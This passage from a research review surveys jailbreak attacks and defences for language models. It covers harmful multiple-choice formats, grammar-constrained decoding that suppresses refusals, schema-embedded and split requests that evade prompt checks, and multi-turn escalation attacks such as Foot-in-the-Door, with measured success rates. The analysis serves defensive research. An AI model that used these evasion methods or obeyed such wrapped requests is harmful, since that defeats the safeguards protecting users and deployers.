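The true rate may be far below this bound. The 20 attempts may also not be independent. Chen and colleagues set the models to pick the most probable token wherever they could, so an attacker who repeated the same prompt under that setting would get nearly the same response each time and would have to vary the wording. By the same calculation, zero refusals of 60 harmless questions is still consistent with a true over-refusal rate of almost one in 20, which users of a quiz application would notice.

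The bound also covers only items like those in the test. The held-out questions were new to the model, but they used the format it had just been trained on. The pilot did not test the study's other six formats, prompts demanding only a letter as the answer, or any model besides Llama 3.1 8B. It also left out the model-written items, on which Llama without this training had reached an ASR of 94.7% to 100%. Nobody designed an attack on the trained model using knowledge of how it had been trained. An attacker with that knowledge would probably try formats missing from the training data, where mismatched generalisation predicts that refusal will fail.

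It would also help to know whether the training restored the model's usual refusal process or taught it a separate rule for one template. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* suggests a possible measure, the *format-refusal gap*. Researchers would take questions that a model refuses in open form, calculate how closely its internal state aligns with the refusal direction in each format, and average the difference. If the gap closed in formats not used in training, this would be some evidence of a general change. The measure still needs values for more models, uncertainty estimates and a rule for choosing the layer before it can be used as a standard.

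### Training a model to ignore the wording

Chen and colleagues' pilot appears to be the only published test of a trained defence on harmful multiple-choice prompts. Several broader methods aim to make refusal depend less on how a request is presented, so they could plausibly help, but the evidence for them comes from other kinds of attack.

One such method is consistency training, which pairs a *clean* prompt containing a harmful request with a *wrapped* prompt that puts the same request inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play scenario. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record the model's own response to the clean prompt, which is normally a refusal, then fine-tune the model to give that response to the wrapped prompt. Because the responses come from the current model, this avoids training it on an older model's outdated policies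 or weaker answers.

The researchers also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its words. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to misleading cues, but matching the words worked better against jailbreaks. Activation matching would also be awkward for multiple-choice questions, because it compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Answer options normally come after the question, so this shared ending would be very short.

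Ordinary fine-tuning on recorded responses may teach a model to recognise particular wordings. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that it does, and propose training on responses that the model generates as it learns. At each step, the model being trained writes a response to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then assigns a probability to each token of that response. Training reduces the difference

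δ = log(probability given by the trained model) − log(probability given by the frozen copy)

averaged over the tokens. If the trained model starts to comply, the frozen copy finds the compliant tokens very unlikely, because it would have refused the clean request. The difference is then large, and training pushes the model away from that response.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. The wrapped versions of the requests came from PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites a request until it works. Ordinary consistency training and the new method performed about equally well against attacks fixed in advance, reducing the attack success rate from 32–38% in the undefended models to 0–4%.

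The researchers then trained an attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it for successful jailbreaks. These attackers jailbroke the undefended models 97% of the time on average. After ordinary consistency training, they succeeded about 12% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B. After the new method, those rates were 0% and 1%. This supports the claim that a defence can look complete on fixed attacks and still have weaknesses an attacker can learn to exploit.

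However, the paper's figures for ordinary training under this adaptive attack are inconsistent. The abstract gives an average defence success of 87%, the introduction gives an attack success of 87%, and the results section gives an average attack success of 5%. Only the last matches the results for individual models. The new method does better than ordinary training whichever figure is right, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

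The two methods protected the third model, gpt-oss-20b, about equally well. But ordinary consistency training reduced its accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, and made it refuse many more harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability but required more computation.

Consistency training could be adapted to forced choice by treating the open question as the clean prompt and the multiple-choice version as the wrapped one. This would work only if the model refuses the open question. Mistral 7B often answered Chen and colleagues' questions in open form, and training it to match its frozen copy on those items would teach it to comply. Harmless questions would need different treatment, since a model should answer an ordinary quiz question by choosing an option, even if it might write an essay in reply to the open version.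 As in the pilot, developers would probably need to mix in harmless multiple-choice questions with suitable answers.

Both consistency studies included multiple-choice questions, but only harmless ones, to measure sycophancy. The user suggested a wrong answer, and the model learned to ignore the suggestion. Han and colleagues reduced the rate at which models adopted it from 15.4% to 8.1%. This shows that training can make a model's choice less sensitive to irrelevant text. Harmful options in a forced choice are harder to handle, because the model can't ignore the options in every multiple-choice question.

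### Refusing partway through an answer

Most refusals come at the start of a response. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) counted refusals in Llama 3 8B's responses to 800 prompts from six kinds of attack. The model began to refuse within the first five tokens 478 times, and later only twice. If an attack gets a model past its opening words without a refusal, the model will probably continue with the answer.

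The researchers therefore trained models to change course in the middle of a harmful answer, using 3,000 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful response. One part of the training shows the model the request and a random length of the harmful response, then teaches it to continue with the safe response. The other part teaches it to make the word "sorry" more probable at every position in the harmful response. With *q* as the request, *r* as the safe response and *h* as the harmful one, the quantity that training minimises is, averaged over the examples,

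−log P(*r* | *q*, first *k* tokens of *h*) − Σ log P("sorry" | *q*, *h* up to each position)

Training never rewards the model for producing the harmful tokens. On Llama 3 70B, the average ASR across the six attacks was 70.6% after standard safety training and 8.8% after this method, while the average helpfulness score barely changed. The method also reduced ASR from 34.9% to 2.2% on Meta's own safety-trained version of the model. These are 2024 models and the attacks did not adapt to the new training, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

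None of the six attacks used multiple-choice questions. The closest was CodeAttack, which rewrites a request as computer code. It still succeeded 21.5% of the time on the newly trained 70B model, compared with 73.0% under the best competing defence.

How much this training could help with a forced choice depends on the length of the answer. In the choose-and-explain format, a model could pick a harmful option and then refuse to explain it, leaving only a letter, which Chen and colleagues would not count as a successful attack. If the prompt demands only a letter, the response ends before the model can change course, and on a question with a correct answer, that letter may contain the hazardous information. The training also encourages "sorry" at the first position, so it might help with letter-only prompts too, but it would have to overcome the instruction to begin with a letter.

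### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons first can consider whether a request is harmful before it chooses an answer letter. In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained six ordinary models to do this. They prompted a larger reasoning model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to keep safety in mind, and fine-tuned the six models to imitate its step-by-step reasoning. Each model also learned to end every step with a label that marks the step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking.

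The researchers tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, using attack prompts written for other models. With PAIR prompts, ASR fell from 52% to 1% on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 0% on Qwen2.5 14B. Mistral 7B improved less, from 40% to 11%. The 70-billion-parameter model that supplied the reasoning had not had this training, and it gave unsafe responses to 17% of the PAIR prompts, more than any of the six models trained on its reasoning. The improvement must therefore have come largely from what the models learned to reason about, not simply from having a reasoning step.

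*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) also trains models to reason about safety, but bases the reasoning on written policies. Several copies of a language model discuss how five policies apply to a request, and another copy removes repetitive or misleading arguments. One of the policies requires helpfulness, to discourage unnecessary refusals. Kumarage and colleagues generated reasoning for 5,000 harmful and 5,000 general prompts and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 9,000 of these examples. They report that both models became more resistant to 12 standard jailbreak templates with little loss of usefulness. The templates were fixed, so this too is a static test.

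Neither study reports results for harmful multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reasoning and forced choice with their tests of Qwen3-8B, which can run with its reasoning on or off. The table gives the model's ASR on the human-written items.

| What the prompt contains | Chinese, reasoning off | Chinese, reasoning on | English, reasoning off | English, reasoning on |
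|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 2.7% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| The question and the options | 12.3% | 10.0% | 23.0% | 55.7% |
| The same, with a multiple-choice label | 38.3% | 33.3% | 63.7% | 95.0% |
| A request to choose an option | 64.3% | 58.0% | 76.3% | 99.3% |
| A request to choose and explain | 96.0% | 86.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| A further request for a procedure | 66.3% | 53.7% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
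| A further request for a better method | 58.0% | 60.0% | 96.3% | 99.3% |

Reasoning reduced compliance slightly in most of the Chinese formats. In English, it greatly increased ASR in three formats, for example from 23.0% to 55.7% when the prompt contained only the question and options. Part of this increase could arise because the study doesn't count a bare letter as a success, so a model that writes more after reasoning will score higher even if it refuses just as often. But the stricter rate also rose in the same format, from 16.7% to 48.7%, so the model was giving harmful explanations much more often.

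These results come from one small model, and nobody has explained the difference between the languages. The English results fit Chen and colleagues' view of how a list of options changes the task, because a model looking for the best option may use its reasoning to compare them. Safety-specific training might redirect that reasoning towards the request as a whole. Researchers could check this by running Zhu and colleagues' trained models on Chen and colleagues' items.

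## Output formats enforced by the server

Most of the multiple-choice experiments used only the prompt to request a certain form of answer, so a model told to reply with one letter could still write "I can't help with that". Such a reply may crash a program that has to read the answer, so many services offer to enforce the format. The developer sends a specification along with the prompt, often a *schema* that lists the fields of a JSON record and the values each may take. The server then lets the model write only text that fits the specification.

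*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) illustrates the difference with harmless questions that have no answer. In one, the model must say how people reacted to a social media post when it sees only the like and reply counts. When instructed in the prompt to return a JSON record with required fields, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the format in all 40 trials to explain that it lacked the evidence. GPT-5.5 kept to the format and invented a reaction every time, but it invented one in only 2% of trials when it could answer in prose.

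Usman also tested five small open models with the format enforced, so they could not decline in prose. They invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials. They had done the same when the prompt only asked for the format, so enforcement did not make them worse. Enforcement matters for models like Haiku, which would otherwise break the format.

### How constrained decoding works

The usual way to enforce a format is constrained decoding. At each step, the server compares the text so far with the specification and works out which of the possible next tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, scales up the rest so that they add up to one, and picks the next token from these. It repeats this until the output is complete. In simplified form, the formula that Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating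 Malicious Code*, give for a token *t* is

P′(*t*) = P(*t*) / (total probability of all permitted tokens), if *t* is permitted

P′(*t*) = 0, if it is not

Suppose a model is almost certain to refuse a request, but the format forbids every token that could open a refusal:

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any refusal opening | 98% | No | 0% |
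| One particular permitted token | 1.5% | Yes | 1.5 / 2 = 75% |
| All other permitted tokens | 0.5% | Yes | 0.5 / 2 = 25% |

Enforcing the format does not change the model's own probabilities, and the most likely permitted token is still three times as likely as the other permitted tokens together. But an opening that the model would almost never have chosen is now the most likely one, and the next token continues a response that began without a refusal.

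Even when the format rules out a refusal, the remaining tokens may form harmless output. To measure how often the output is harmful, Zhang, Lu and Li sent 502 requests for malicious code to ten models and restricted the output to valid code in an ordinary programming language. The average ASR rose from 22.0% to 67.4% on five models offered through commercial services, and from 54.9% to 81.8% on five that the researchers ran themselves. Under a stricter measure, which counts only code that does what the request specified, the rate for the commercial services rose from 11.0% to 36.6%.

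The researchers attribute this to a gap in safety training, which teaches models to refuse in ordinary language but not what to do when they can't use it. This is a case of mismatched generalisation, but here the enforced format also prevents the model from giving the refusal it learned.

### When a refusal still fits the format

If the enforced format includes a free-text field, the model can refuse there and the output is still valid. Usman found something similar when GPT-5.5 was given a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. When asked to choose the customer's mood from a closed list, the model invented one in all 20 trials, but when asked for a representative quote in a free-text field, it never invented one and wrote that no quote was available.

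However, the person who writes the specification decides how much room it leaves the model to refuse. In a test by Zhang, Lu and Li, GPT-5 often responded to malicious requests with a placeholder statement that does nothing. When the researchers tightened the format to exclude it, ASR on one set of requests rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. A customer using the bookshop's chat assistant could not change the format this way, because the bookshop writes the specification. The danger is greater when a developer accesses a model directly through a service that accepts specifications, or runs a copy of an open model.

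### Content that a prompt check does not see

An attacker can write an innocent prompt and put the harmful content in the output format specification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* that this opens a separate route to the model, because most safeguards check only the prompt.

The researchers tested 13 models on five public sets of harmful requests. They accessed the models through OpenAI's and Google's own services, a hosting company, and two common server programs run on their own machines. One of their attacks puts the harmful request in the specification in plain words. The other splits the request between the prompt and the specification so that neither looks harmful alone. This second attack had an average ASR of 94.3% on GPT-5 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

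A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B supports their central point. A safeguard called JBShield, which examines how the model processes the prompt, cut the success rate of one prompt-based jailbreak from 65.9% to 0%. When the researchers put the same attack's content in the specification instead, it succeeded 74.1% of the time, with or without JBShield.

These rates may be out of date. The researchers told OpenAI and Google about the problem in early 2025, and outsiders can't see what either company has changed since. The study left out Anthropic, whose public interface lacked the feature. An older version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide describes a public beta from November 2025. The feature is now generally available, so Claude models need the same test.

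### Checking the specification

The obvious defence is to give the safeguard the specification as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this, and the table shows the ASR for each attack according to what the safeguard could read.

| What the safeguard reads | Request in plain words in the specification | Request split between prompt and specification |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 95.8% | 94.3% to 99.5% |
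| The specification | 7.9% | 92.7% to 97.8% |
| The specification and the prompt together | Not reported | 75.8% |

The figures for the first attack are averages over GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first two ranges for the split attack cover four newer models, and the 75.8% is for GPT-4o on one set of requests.

Checking the specification is worthwhile against the simple attack. The researchers designed the split attack to get past such a check, so this is closer to an adaptive test than most results on structured prompts. Even a joint check missed most of these attacks. The exact share is uncertain because the paper gives three different detection rates (18.5%, 24.2% and 28.6%), which imply an ASR between about 71% and 81%. All the checks used general-purpose models or moderation services, so one trained on this kind of attack might do better.

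The joint check also depends on seeing both parts at once. When the attacker sent them in separate messages, the GPT-4o check's detection rate fell to 5.3% because the check read each request alone. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to reread the whole conversation every time.

AI agents receive structured descriptions of the programs they can use. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that this structure weakens the model's internal signs of refusal, and proposes rewriting the descriptions as plain text for a separate safety check. If the check finds the request harmful, the system blocks tool use and starts the response with a refusal for the model to complete. This should help when formatting obscures the harm, but the check still has to recognise a harmful request that has been split up.

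None of this helps against the attack on code generation, where the specification is the standard grammar of a programming language and contains nothing harmful. The harmful request is in the prompt, so an ordinary prompt check could catch it. A deployer who accepts specifications from users needs to check both the specification and the prompt.

### Checking the finished output

Checking the finished output has an advantage over both, because it examines what the model wrote, however the request arrived. Zhang and colleagues discuss such checks but did not test them. They say that output checks are slow, expensive and prone to false alarms, and that services often omit them. They also argue that a harmful response can look identical to a legitimate record from a safety test, in which case checking the output alone could not distinguish them.

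This last objection matters to a company that uses a model to process examples of harmful text, but most deployers have no reason to let usable instructions for serious harm through in either case. A forced choice is harder to check because the whole output may be one letter. The check would then have to cover the prompt, specification and output together.

Evidence from ordinary software shows that a valid format does not guarantee a safe output. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders. Enforcing the format, rather than asking for it in the prompt, did not increase the rate of unsafe acceptances in any of four models, and it reduced the rate from 13.3% to 8.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. But Gemma 2 2B still had a rate of 41.7% with the format enforced. The paper recommends checking every finished record against a safety policy and blocking the transaction if the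 check itself fails. The tests used orders rather than jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence of how well these measures would stop an attacker.

### Training for enforced formats

Some defences change the model so that it behaves safely when it cannot refuse in words. Zhang, Lu and Li trained three open models to refuse malicious requests when they can and otherwise to produce decoy code, which is valid but unrelated to the request. For each of 2,000 malicious prompts, the training data ranked a refusal above decoy code, and decoy code above harmful code. The researchers drew the decoys from a large collection of ordinary programs because an attacker could exclude a single fixed response by tightening the format.

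They report that this reduced ASR under the enforced format to below the ASR with no attack, with only a small loss in ordinary coding ability. However, if the model mistook a legitimate request for a malicious one, the user would receive an irrelevant program and no sign that the model had declined.

Zhang and colleagues tested an existing method called *circuit breakers*, which trains a model to divert its internal processing when a harmful answer starts to form. On 50 requests to Llama 3 8B, it reduced the ASR of the plain-words attack from 84% to 32% and left the model about as good at producing valid records. When they combined that attack with a conventional jailbreak prompt, ASR was 78% even with the defence, so testing the plain-words attack alone would have made circuit breakers look much stronger than they are. The split attack's ASR was only 14% with the defence, but it was just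 24% without it, probably because the model was too weak to put the request back together.

### Reserving a place for refusal

A deployer who writes the specification can include a value that means "refused", like a refusal option in a multiple-choice template. Nobody appears to have tested this on harmful requests under constrained decoding. The closest experiments are Usman's, which used a value for "insufficient evidence", and the results depend heavily on the model. When the prompt asked for the format, adding the value cut GPT-5.5's rate of invented answers from 100% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented an answer in 90% of trials with or without the value, and the nine open models did so in 60% to 100%.

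When the server enforced the format, five open models had 40 trials each in which they could have declined to fill in the main fields, and none ever did. Two of them used the value for declining in a less important field, so they were able to produce it. One of the five, Llama 3.1 8B, also hardly ever picked the refusal option in Chen and colleagues' test. Declining for lack of evidence is different from refusing to cause harm, but both results suggest that a small model may ignore a refusal option it has not been trained to use.

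Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger version in which the decoder always permits certain refusal tokens, whatever the specification contains. In the worked example, the refusal would keep its 98% probability. An attacker who writes the specification could not remove this option, which is an important advantage over a refusal field. The proposal is untested, and it would help little if the attack has already made the model unlikely to refuse.

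### Returning refusals outside the format

The large providers already let some refusals bypass the format, according to their documentation. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide describes a separate refusal field in the response, outside the developer's schema, and a different signal for output cut short by a content filter. The refusal field was introduced with structured outputs in August 2024, when Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* described it as new. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* said the model would still be able to refuse unsafe requests.

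The current version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide states that a refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the response has the stop reason "refusal" and may not match the required format. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* guide attributes that stop reason to classifiers that check the output as the model writes it, and lists refusals written by the model itself separately, as ordinary text. Neither guide states whether the model can start a refusal that the format forbids, or whether a classifier has to stop the response.

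Google likewise promises in its *Structured outputs* guide that responses will follow the supplied schema. Google Cloud lists several reasons for stopping a response, including possible safety violations and prohibited content. These reasons indicate that a filter intervened rather than that the model declined.

All of this is documentation, and none of it measures how often harmful requests in an enforced format end in a refusal. The limited evidence available suggests that a separate channel for refusals isn't enough. OpenAI's refusal field already existed when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, but without an additional safeguard, both of their attacks still succeeded on at least 96% of requests in every test set.

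The signals also work only if the deployer's software checks for them. Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Software that mistakes a refusal for a formatting fault and automatically retries is worse, because it gives the attacker more attempts. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

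## Whether a multi-turn attack is more than repeated attempts

After a refusal, the user can rephrase the request, ask for something milder, or build on what the model has already said. Attacks that use several turns often succeed where a single request fails. This has three plausible explanations, and each calls for a different defence.

The simplest explanation for why multi-turn attacks work is that a conversation gives the attacker more attempts. If so, defenders gain most by making each attempt less likely to work and by limiting how many attempts a user gets, for example by slowing down an account after repeated refusals. Limiting the length of each conversation would achieve little, because the attacker can start a new one.

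Another explanation is that the conversation gradually fills up with material on the topic, including the model's own helpful answers. A model that learned to refuse mainly from single requests may be less reliable in this setting. A developer could train the model on long conversations, shorten the history it receives, or use a separate check that judges each new request without the history.

The order of the attacker's steps may also matter. The bookshop customer who asks about one alibi after another makes each question look like a small extension of the last. A well-planned attack of this kind could be short and meet no refusals, so limits on attempts or length would not stop it. The defender would need to track where the conversation is heading, which requires an observation scope of more than one turn.

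### Fresh attempts and retries

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for the first explanation. Yang and colleagues tested automated attacks on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models, and found that multi-turn attacks were roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn attacks several times, once they accounted for an attacker's ability to learn from refusals. On this view, comparing a ten-turn conversation with one single-turn attempt mostly measures the effect of nine extra tries.

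Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reach a different conclusion. They reviewed 45 multi-turn attacks and ran experiments to separate the effect of organising a conversation from the effect of lengthening it. In one experiment, they compared three ways of making 100 harmful requests: asking directly, retrying with slightly different wording after each refusal, and using Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), an attack that starts with safe, related topics and gradually becomes more sensitive. The retries and FITD each had up to ten turns.

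The figures in the last column of the table are calculated rather than taken from the experiment. They come from the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the direct success rate and *k* is the number of attempts, here ten.

| Model | Direct request | Retrying after refusal | Gradual escalation | Formula for ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
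| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Retrying hardly helped, while escalation helped a great deal on every model. This is good evidence that escalation does more than give the attacker extra chances within one conversation. It doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who compared multi-turn attacks with fresh single-turn attacks. Li and colleagues did not test fresh attacks, and a retry differs from one because it takes place in a conversation that already contains a refusal.

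The formula shows how much this matters. With *p* at 12%, five independent attempts would succeed at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.12)^5 ≈ 47%

of cases, and ten attempts in about 72%. GPT-4o yielded to retrying only 18% of the time. If the opening request worked on 12 of the 100 requests, as it did when asked directly, then all the retries together broke only six of the remaining 88. Spread over ten retries, that is a success rate of about 0.7% each, far below the 12% for an opening request.

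Attempts within a conversation are not independent, for at least two reasons. First, the earlier refusal stays in the text that the model continues, and another refusal is a natural continuation. Second, the model has just refused the requests that are retried, so they include most of the requests it would refuse every time. Starting a new conversation removes the first problem but not the second.

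How much an early refusal matters also depends on the model. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and ran it in five-turn conversations. When the target refused in the first two turns, the attacks could recover against Qwen2.5-7B but rarely did against gpt-oss-20b. Retries may therefore be more useful against some models than Li and colleagues' results suggest.

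The formula's predictions are close to the escalation results on three of the four models, but this may be a coincidence. The formula gives the highest success rate that independent attempts could reach for a given average. If the same requests always worked and the rest never did, repeating them would not raise the rate. Trying each direct request ten times on GPT-4o could therefore give a success rate anywhere between about 12% and 72%. Escalation is near the top of that range, but only a test that sent each request in ten new conversations could show whether it beats resampling.

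Such a test would need to allow each approach the same number of messages to the target model. A ten-turn escalation should be compared with ten single requests, or with 40 if the attacker may restart the escalation three times. The single requests should include good single-turn jailbreaks, which may have a much higher *p* than a plain question.

Comparisons of existing attacks give no general answer. In tests on standard harmful requests, He and colleagues found that AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated single-turn attack, succeeded 71% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 64% for Crescendo and 35% for ActorAttack, both multi-turn attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 4% for AutoDAN-Turbo, 11% for Crescendo and 41% for ActorAttack. These figures are for one run per request, but a single run of an automated attack can involve many queries, so they also don't show how the attacks would compare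 if each were allowed the same number of queries.

### Context and the order of the steps

Retrying is also a poor test of the context explanation, because a conversation full of refusals contains no helpful answers and is probably shorter than an escalating one with the same number of turns. Li and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which every conversation had the same number of preliminary questions before a final harmful request. They used 50 final requests and seven older open models. They took the preliminary questions from a set labelled by how malicious each question was, and arranged them in three ways.

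| Preliminary questions | Average ASR, seven models | Range | ASR on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily more malicious | 89% | 72% to 100% | 82% |
| Mild ones repeated | 77% | 46% to 100% | 46% |
| Mixed levels in random order | 60% | 24% to 100% | 48% |

The rising order worked best on average, and by a large margin on Llama 3. The researchers describe it as strongest on all seven models, but in their results it tied with repeated mild questions on two versions of Vicuna and with a random order on Mistral.

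The arrangement with repeated mild questions is the more informative comparison because it adds context without escalation. It still succeeded on at least 46% of requests to every model, so escalation does not seem necessary for many of these attacks. The table doesn't include conversations without preliminary questions, so we can't tell how much of that success came from the mild context. The random order can put an openly malicious question near the start, which may provoke an early refusal and make the rest of the conversation harder. Its low score on Vicuna, 24% to 28%, may therefore reflect the harm from a bad order more than the benefit of gradual escalation.

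A related test supports the idea that order matters, but not that one order is always best. The researchers kept the number of steps and the final level of malice the same and varied only how quickly the conversation escalated. On Llama 3, the final ASR ranged from 20% to 96%. Steady escalation gave the highest average ASR across the seven models, but other patterns worked better on some of them. A defence that only recognises steady escalation could therefore miss attacks that stay mild for longer and then escalate suddenly.

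He et al. observed something similar in attacks that their model learned. In successful conversations, the attacker's messages usually began harmless and became more harmful. Failed conversations often became openly harmful too soon or stayed harmless for too long. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments on ordering.

Attackers may succeed more often when they choose each step in response to the model than when they follow a set order. Li and colleagues compared three versions of an automated attack, X-Teaming, with the same seven-turn limit and number of retries. Against GPT-4o, a fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time. A version that chose among several plans by score reached 64%, and one in which a language model read the whole conversation and chose the next move reached 82%. The rates against Gemini 3.1 Flash were 27%, 34% and 47%. The two adaptive versions also had more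 plans to choose from, so not all of the increase came from reading the replies. Even so, a defence tested only against scripted conversations may look better than it is.

### What equal budgets do to the rankings

Published multi-turn attacks differ in how many messages they may send, how often they may restart, and which judge scores the result. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five of them from interchangeable parts to hold these conditions constant. It tested the attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 interactions per request and then with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. A further comparison counted a success only if three different automated judges agreed. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

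| Attack | Up to 50 interactions, own judge | Up to 10 interactions, own judge | Up to 10 interactions, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

With the smaller budget, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming lost 43% to 57% of their success. Much of their original advantage therefore came from searching more, since these attacks can backtrack, switch approach or start again. The success of Crescendo and FITD hardly changed, so the number of attempts explains very little of it.

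The judge made an even bigger difference to FITD. On GPT-4o with the smaller budget, FITD's ASR fell from 79.3% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. That requirement is very strict, since a successful attack counts as a failure if any one judge misses it. The drop still matters for Li and colleagues' comparison, because their 71% for escalation on GPT-4o came from FITD, although they used a different judge and different requests. They applied the same judge to direct requests and retries, so a generally lenient judge would not by itself explain why escalation scored higher. But a judge could be especially likely to count the partial or indirect answers that escalation tends to produce as successes. The advantage of escalation is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

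Zhang and colleagues then swapped individual parts between attacks. The method of writing the messages affected success most, and the rules for revising or retrying them had moderate effects. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message during the conversation, so they can use the target's replies. This agrees with the results for the three versions of X-Teaming.

Resampling also worked within multi-turn attacks. X-Teaming prepares a different strategy for each new conversation, whereas Crescendo uses the same general strategy every time and relies on chance to vary the messages. When the researchers gave both methods the same rules for revising and retrying, repeated runs eventually reached similar success rates, and Crescendo reached them sooner. An attempt can therefore be a whole conversation, so a service that limits retries within a conversation but allows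 unlimited new conversations does not limit the total number of attempts.

*MT-JailBench* mainly compares multi-turn attacks with each other, and these comparisons include no single-turn attack with the same budget. They show that extra attempts inflate many published results, but not whether a conversation works better than the same number of separate requests.

### How many of the turns were needed

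An attacker may need ten turns to discover a message that works but only two to use it. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured this difference by taking the messages from an attack, removing some from the beginning, and sending the rest in a new conversation. The target model wrote new replies. They call the shortest remaining sequence that reaches the original level of success the *effective horizon*, and divide it by the original length:

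effective-horizon ratio = fewest final messages needed / messages in the original attack

If the last two messages of a four-turn attack are enough, the ratio is 0.5. The researchers used two automated methods, X-Teaming and TROJail, and allowed attacks of up to five turns. For successful attacks of three or more turns, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger set of 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average was 0.51.

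The shortest attacks are the most relevant to this question. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5, if the final message alone was enough, or 1, if both messages were needed. The reported averages of 0.73 and 0.68 therefore mean that the final message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases. In those cases, the attack took two turns to find but was a single-turn jailbreak. Longer attacks usually needed more than one message, which resampling single requests doesn't explain.

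The method probably makes attacks look somewhat shorter than they are. Wei and colleagues replayed each attack at every possible length and kept the shortest version that worked. Because the target's replies vary from run to run, each extra replay is another chance for a short version to succeed by luck. They acknowledge that repeating the replays would give more reliable estimates.

He and colleagues got a similar result by a different method. They removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful attacks, kept the final message, and let the target answer again. The attack still worked after 52.9% of these removals. It failed after the rest, so those exchanges seemed necessary, but some of these attacks may have failed only because the target happened to answer differently the second time. A control that regenerated the last answer without removing anything would show how often this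 happens.

Many attacks work with much less accumulated context, which weakens the explanation that they succeed because of it. But neither study shows that the removed turns were useless. As Wei and colleagues point out, the attacker may have used them to work out what to ask next.

Extra context may even hinder an attacker. Wei and colleagues gave failed attacks five more turns, continuing either from the full conversation or from a shortened history that preserved the best progress so far. Averaged over six models, continuing from the full conversation raised X-Teaming's ASR by 8.8 percentage points, and continuing from the shortened history raised it by 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the final rates were 22.0% with the full conversation and 33.9% with the shortened history. However, finding the shortened history meant replaying messages to the target, so the shortened-history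 approach used more queries as well as less context.

This suggests that defenders should be cautious about relying on conversation length as a warning sign. An attacker could do the searching on one account, or on a similar model elsewhere, and then send only the few messages needed. A monitor still has reason to check the earlier turns, because on average about half of them mattered and nothing in a live conversation shows which ones.

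### Folding a conversation into one message

If many turns are unnecessary, a single message may be enough. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using 537 conversations in which human testers had jailbroken a model. They used fixed rules to combine all the user's messages from each conversation into one message, in the original order and without the model's replies. They tried three structured prompt formats and compared the results with replaying the original conversation.

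| Model | Original conversation | Each format alone | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

The researchers emphasise that the single messages did up to 17.5 percentage points better than the conversations, a figure from the last column, which gives the attacker three tries against one. Across the 12 combinations of model and format, the single message did better in six and worse in six, with an average advantage of less than two points. When only responses with the highest possible harmfulness score were counted, the single message did worse in ten of the 12.

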